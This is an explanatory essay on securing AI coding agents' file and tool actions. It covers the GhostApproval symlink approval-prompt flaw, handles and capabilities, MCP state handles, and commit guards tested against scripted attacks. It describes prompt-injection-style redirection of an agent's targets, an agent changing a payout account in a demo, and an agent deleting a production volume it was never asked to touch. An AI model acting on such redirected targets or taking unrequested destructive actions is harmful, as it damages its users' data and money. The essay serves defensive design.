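When software can't tell whether a target is the intended one, a developer may have it ask the user. The user can catch a mistake only if the prompt includes the information that reveals it. *GhostApproval*, published by the security firm Wiz in July 2026, describes coding assistants whose approval prompts named a link but not what it pointed to.

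The makers disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Anthropic replied in February, a day after Wiz reported it, that it fell outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks a product aims to withstand. The user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when they started Claude Code there, and had then approved the edit. On this view, Mascellino writes, the user is responsible for the decision.

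Wiz argued that consent requires accurate information. Someone who approves a change to a settings file in the project hasn't meaningfully agreed to a change in a different file elsewhere on the computer.

AWS, Cursor and Google treated the problem as a vulnerability and issued fixes. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a missing check on links that lead outside the workspace. AWS fixed this in version 1.69.0 of the software behind its Amazon Q assistant. Cursor fixed the problem in version 3.0, under the same CVE number as the flaw involving failed path resolution. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's reports but had not released fixes when Wiz published.

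Claude Code now shows a warning as well. Anthropic told Wiz in July that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both companies could be right if the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz reported. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow links and warn users before writing to sensitive files.

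Anthropic's argument is partly right, because a hostile project can do harm in many ways, for instance through its build scripts, and no prompt can make it safe to work in one. But a user who trusts a folder is judging what is in it, and a link can lead to something outside it. The AWS bulletin also covers a flaw that could be exploited only if the user had agreed to trust the workspace, and AWS fixed that one too. Wiz has the stronger argument about what a prompt should display. The program has to find the real target anyway to check it, so showing it takes little extra work, and users have even more need to see it if they are responsible for the decision.

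Wiz recommends that tools follow links before they display a prompt, warn explicitly when the target is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user answers. Some of the assistants changed the file first and then offered to undo the change, which isn't the same as asking for approval.

For a link, the prompt should show the resolved path, but the standard form of a name is often useless to a person. Few people would recognise Jane Doe from the identifier 248289761001. The prompt should also show the details that distinguish the target from anything the user might confuse it with.

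| Action | What a brief prompt might show | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the launch notes | The title | The folder, owner and date, and whether another file has the same title |
| Write through a link | The path the agent wrote | The resolved path, with a warning that it is outside the workspace |
| Email Alex | The display name | The full address, and whether the user has written to it before |
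| Delete a storage volume | The volume's ID | Its name, the environments that use it and the date of its last separate backup |

These details should come from the system that holds the target, because an agent that has confused two volumes will describe the one it meant. The user shouldn't have to compare letter shapes, since Thaler considers visual inspection unreliable for security decisions.

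Prompts with this much detail take time to read, and users who see dozens of them a day will probably stop reading them. A developer could save them for deletions, messages to outsiders and cases where the resolved target differs from what the name suggests. Refusing should also be easy. In Claude Code, a user can refuse with a comment, such as which file they meant, and the model receives the comment so that it can continue.

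The action or its target may also change while the user decides. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automatic checker that addresses part of this problem. After approving a tool call, the checker converts the tool's name and inputs to a standard form and calculates a hash. Just before the tool runs, the system calculates the hash again and refuses the call if the hashes differ. The same method could tie a person's approval to the exact call they saw.

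The paper says this prevents changes between the check and the use, but it only prevents changes to the call. The hash covers the path that the agent wrote, not the file at that path. If someone replaces the file while the user is reading the prompt, the path stays the same, the hashes match and the tool acts on the replacement.

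## What can a system hold on to instead of a name?

After a person approves an edit, a tool can avoid writing to a replacement file by keeping a handle to the original file instead of its name. A handle is a reference that the system issues and that stays attached to one object even if the object's names change. A common example is the file descriptor a program receives when it opens a file.

### Opening the file once

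An agent's editing tool could use a descriptor to change the launch notes in three steps.

1. It opens "notes.txt" and receives a descriptor for the file.
2. Through the descriptor, it reads the file's details, such as its i-node number, its owner and how many hard links it has.
3. If these are acceptable, it reads and writes the text through the same descriptor.

The details in the second step don't show whether the file is in the workspace, because an i-node doesn't record a path. So the tool has to control how the path resolves when it opens the file.

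Holding on to a file can also lead the agent to edit the wrong version. Many editors save a document by writing a new file and giving it the old one's name. If a colleague saves the notes this way while the agent is planning, the agent's descriptor still refers to the old version. That version no longer has a name, and the agent's edit disappears with it once every program has closed the file. The tool can catch most of these cases by looking up "notes.txt" again just before it writes. If the i-node number differs from the descriptor's, somebody has replaced the notes and the agent should read them again.

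### Keeping a path inside a folder

A program can also hold a descriptor for a folder and open files relative to it. On Linux, the openat2 call does this and lets the program restrict the lookup. The operating system follows the path, enforces the restriction and returns a descriptor for the file, so the program has no separate check that could go out of date.

Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes two ways to confine a path lookup to a folder. With RESOLVE_BENEATH, the call fails if any step of the lookup leaves the folder. With RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, the system treats the folder as the root directory, so a link to "/shared" leads to "shared" inside the folder.

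The programming language Go added a similar feature, os.Root, in version 1.24. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, explains that on Unix systems os.Root holds a descriptor for the folder and keeps track of the folder even if someone renames it. On Windows, nobody can rename or delete the folder while the program has it open.

Here is what each would do with "docs" in the workspace "/work/app".

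| What "docs" is | RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | os.Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative link to another folder in the workspace | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |
| A link to "/shared/handbook" | Refuses | Looks for "/work/app/shared/handbook" | Refuses |
| A link to "/work/app/manual" | Refuses | Looks for "/work/app/work/app/manual" | Refuses |
| An outside folder mounted at that point | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |

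In the third row, RESOLVE_BENEATH and os.Root refuse a harmless link because it is written as a full path from the root. RESOLVE_IN_ROOT is riskier for an agent because, if the workspace has its own "shared/handbook", the agent gets the wrong handbook and no error.

Neil left mounted folders out of os.Root's protection because creating one takes administrator rights, which the attackers he had in mind don't have. According to Go's documentation, os.Root also doesn't block device files or the special files in "/proc". openat2 has separate settings for refusing mounts and all symbolic links, but the manual advises developers to make these settings configurable because so many people use mounts and symbolic links.

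Neither feature stops hard links, since a hard link gives the system nothing to follow. They also don't enforce deny rules within the workspace, so the program still has to compare the file it opened with the one in the rule.

The protection also depends on the platform. When Go code runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, os.Root can't open files relative to a folder's descriptor, so it remains vulnerable to symlink races. According to the Linux manual, the first version of the restriction in the FreeBSD operating system had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD later replaced it.

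Neil recommends os.Root wherever a program combines a fixed folder with a file name it receives from outside, as a coding agent's file tools routinely do.

### A program that serves two masters

Handles can carry permission too. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the company let it write to any file in that folder. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output.

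The company kept its billing records in the same folder. One user gave the billing file's name as the place for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the records.

The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write to any file in the system folder, it would also block users who had a right to write there. If it refused to write only to the billing file, it would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. The company then gave programs a way to specify which of two permissions they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

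Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and the compiler would not look up files by name. A file descriptor can serve as a capability. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

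Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access lists are fundamentally different in a formal model of programs.

An agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts with its user's permissions, but the name of its target may come from an email or web page that a stranger wrote. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool on the particular account or customer that the model supplies.

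In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain changed the shop's payout account to one the owner hadn't approved. Mellafe Zuvic then added a check that compares each value with a list from the operator, and the check blocked the same call. It also blocked all 48 variations in a fixed test set, including ones with lookalike characters and unusual spaces. The list has to come from outside the model, because text that can change the model's choice of account could also change a list the model wrote.

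An approved list is still weaker than a capability, because the model chooses among the entries. If the list contains two suppliers, the agent can pay the wrong one. A user gets closer to Hardy's solution by attaching the launch notes to a request instead of describing them. If the application then lets the agent edit only the attached document, a web page can't redirect the edit to a different document.

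### Identifiers that come from a lookup

An agent's runtime, the software that carries out its tool calls, can apply the same idea to contacts, pages and accounts, for example when handling a request to email Alex about the launch.

1. The model asks the runtime to find contacts called Alex.
2. The runtime finds two, stores their addresses and gives the model the labels "c1" and "c2" with a description of each.
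3. The model calls the email tool with "c1".
4. The runtime finds "c1" in its own table and sends the email to the stored address. It refuses any label that isn't in the table, and any address that the model writes itself.

The model can no longer invent an address or retype a lookalike in ordinary letters, though it can still choose "c2". The same method would have prevented the duplicate folders in Cursor, where the model replaced a curly apostrophe in a path with a straight one, because the model wouldn't have written the path.

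Several agent systems already work partly like this. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime in which the model can select a registered service or an existing code repository but can't supply its own web address or credential. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, records the page and gives each element a short reference, such as "e12". If the reference is no longer in the current record, the tool returns an error and suggests making a new record. But the same field also accepts a description, such as a button named "Submit", which Playwright has to match to the page when it acts, so an agent that uses a description loses that protection.

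Short references are also riskier to miscopy. A model that writes "e20" instead of "e10" may name a different valid element, whereas an error in a long random identifier will almost certainly match nothing.

The programmer antirez describes an editing tool that gives each line of a file a number and a four-character tag calculated from its text. The model has to supply both to change a line. The tag lets the tool detect a wrong line number, or a line that has changed since the model read it. This check fails if the expected and actual text happen to produce the same tag, a risk antirez mentions while considering longer tags.

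### Why MCP moved from sessions to handles

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects agents to tools, adopted explicit identifiers in its July 2026 version. Earlier versions let a server keep data such as a shopping cart in a session, a period of contact with one client. When the model sent a request to add an item, the server added it to that session's cart.

Peter Alexander explains in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (2026) why tying a cart to a session was unreliable. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a cart could vanish before the agent added a second item. Many desktop programs kept one session open for as long as they ran, so separate conversations shared a cart. "The cart" meant different things in different clients, and the server had no way to determine which meaning applied.

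In the new version, the server creates a cart and returns an identifier, which the model is supposed to include in later calls. Several agents shopping for one order can share a cart while each uses its own browser. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement, argues that identifiers often work better than sessions because the model can see them and pass them between steps.

MCP treats these identifiers as plain text and doesn't require a server to issue them or reject invented ones. Alexander acknowledges that a model could write an identifier slightly wrong, or lose one when software shortens a long conversation, though he says current models copy identifiers reliably.

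Alexander also departs from Hardy on permission. Where users sign in, he advises servers to check the user's identity on every call, whatever identifier the model supplies. This makes sense because the identifier is text that ends up in chat logs and other agents' instructions, where anyone who sees it can copy it. By contrast, a program can't get access to a file by copying the number of another program's descriptor. If a server has no sign-in, it can check only that the caller has the identifier, so Alexander recommends a long random one that expires.

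### Handles that expire

An identifier that was valid when the runtime issued it can be inappropriate to use an hour later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws a coding agent's handles when the agent finishes part of a task.

In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program. At first it can use only the main file and its tests. When it needs a second file, it requests access, and PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing that file because the task's written rules allow it. Once the tests pass, the handles stop working. The file's name is still in the conversation, but the model can't use the name to change the file again without a new grant.

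Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle after the part of the task it was issued for had ended, and the other version allowed all ten. That result was almost inevitable given how the versions differed. It confirms that withdrawal works, but doesn't show that agents often misuse old handles. PORTICO also depends on someone writing rules that correctly describe what each task needs.

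### Binding an approval to a file

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) combines several of these methods in ZTAC, a prototype for macOS. The agent can't open files itself, so it sends each request to a separate program, the broker. The broker follows the path, records the i-node of the file it finds and decides whether to allow the action. When it carries out the request, it goes through the folders one at a time and refuses any symbolic link that has appeared since that decision. For a read, it also confirms that it has reached the i-node it recorded.

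If a request needs a person's approval, the broker shows that person the file it found instead of the name the agent used. The approval covers that file and works once. If someone replaces the file before the agent uses the approval, the broker no longer accepts the approval.

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. A list of permitted tools and commands failed to stop 66. Adding a sandbox like those in current coding agents reduced this to 56. ZTAC let two succeed and held 14 for a person to review. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address and did not involve names.

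He also removed ZTAC's protections one or two at a time. Two more attacks succeeded when approvals no longer covered the specific file or the state of the code repository. In a separate test, someone swapped a folder for a link during a request. The swap worked in all ten trials when both the folder-by-folder walk and the ban on background programs were missing, but never when either was in place.

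Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, so other attackers may do better. While building his system, he also found eight flaws in it, seven of them gaps between a name and an object, so even a developer who understands this problem well can evidently reproduce it. For example, an approval covered the text of a request but not the file behind it, so the file could change before the agent used it.

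ZTAC's protection also interferes with some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. For example, it doesn't let a program that the agent runs start another program, which many development tools need to do.

### Checking the facts at the moment of writing

A handle keeps track of which object the agent chose, but the object can still change. For example, someone can withdraw an approval stored in a database record while the record's identifier stays the same. A commit guard deals with this by testing a condition at the moment of the write and blocking the write if the condition fails.

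In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (first version September 2026), Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of guard on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. Three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) proposed 3,456 actions, and the researchers replayed each one under every guard. A later revision repeated the comparison on the PostgreSQL database.

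One operation promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, for others to use. The agent sees that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows promotion. The record is at version 17, but something else changes before the agent's write arrives.

| What changes | Global counter | Version number | Condition on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
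| An audit field changes, and the version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a note elsewhere, and the version stays at 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Of the three cases, only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. The global counter goes up whenever anything in the system changes, so it blocks the promotion in all three. The version number goes up only when the snapshot's own record changes, but it doesn't distinguish an audit entry from a failed validation. The third guard, the only one that gets all three cases right, ignores versions and tests whether the snapshot is still valid, unpromoted and allowed.

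When a change was harmless in the PostgreSQL test, the counter blocked every write, the version number blocked 80% and the condition blocked none. The 80% reflects the mix of cases, since four of the five kinds of harmless change apparently updated the record's version. Across all scripted decisions, agents completed the task safely 29.0% of the time with the counter, 38.1% with the version number and 74.4% with the condition. No guard allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had specified.

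Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. A program that checked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step did no better, because the researchers placed each change between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2%. A check just before the write therefore prevents most accidents, but it doesn't protect against someone who can control the timing.

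### Who should hold the version number?

A version check compares the record's current version number with the one the agent saw. The runtime can save that number when it reads the record, or the model can supply it with the proposed action. In the replay of the models' proposals, checks using the runtime's number allowed no unsafe writes, while checks using the model's number allowed them in 4.9% of decisions.

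The failures happened when the model wrote the wrong version number and another change then made that number current. An agent that has seen version 17 might write 18 by mistake. If the snapshot then fails validation, its version becomes 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion.

Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number accurately and stayed at or below 1.1%. Today's strongest models would probably make few such errors, but the runtime already has the number, so there is no benefit in having the model repeat it.

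The message the runtime sends the model after a block also affects how often the model retries the action, though the guard can block each new attempt. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,839 blocked actions that had become unsafe. When the message included only the version change and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the model retried in 48.2% of cases. Providing the record's current state instead lowered the rate to 26.6%. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%.

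### Conditions nobody thought of

A condition protects only against the problems its author anticipated. The researchers tested five hazards outside the stated conditions, such as an expired approval or a newer snapshot that someone else had already promoted. The condition guard let all five through. The counter and the runtime's version number stopped three of them, because those three also updated the record. All three guards missed the other two, which changed data elsewhere without advancing the counter.

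One of these two involved deleting a file that another job had just started to use. Checking for references before deleting worked if the other job had already saved its reference to the file. If the job was saving its reference during the deletion, the check missed it in all 100 trials. The deletion became safe only when both operations had to take the same lock, so that one waited for the other. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, and it works only if every program that creates a reference also takes it.

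A cautious design could use different guards for different actions. Before an irreversible deletion, it makes sense to check both that the version is unchanged and that the stated conditions hold, even if harmless updates sometimes force the agent to start again. For a job that is easy to restart or undo, checking only the conditions would cause fewer interruptions. Almost any change to the text of the launch notes could affect an edit, so a version check is probably better for them.

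The percentages won't carry over to a real company, because the researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, scripted the races and used small models on their own machines. A system with constant audit updates would gain much more from a precise condition than one whose records rarely change.

### A valid handle on the wrong thing

Every method here takes effect after the agent has chosen a target. In the PocketOS accident, the volume ID was valid, and a version check would have allowed the deletion because the agent's mistake didn't depend on any change to the volume.

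Other controls might have stopped the deletion. The agent's task didn't call for deleting anything, so a system like PORTICO, with suitable rules, wouldn't have given it a handle that allowed deletion. A commit guard could have required that no production environment used the volume, but someone would have had to write that condition in advance.

Even those controls may not help when the model makes a wrong choice that the task allows. If the user meant Alex Chen and the model picks the label for Alex Kumar, the runtime finds the stored address, confirms that it issued the label and sends the launch notes to Kumar. To prevent that, the agent has to ask the user before it sends anything.
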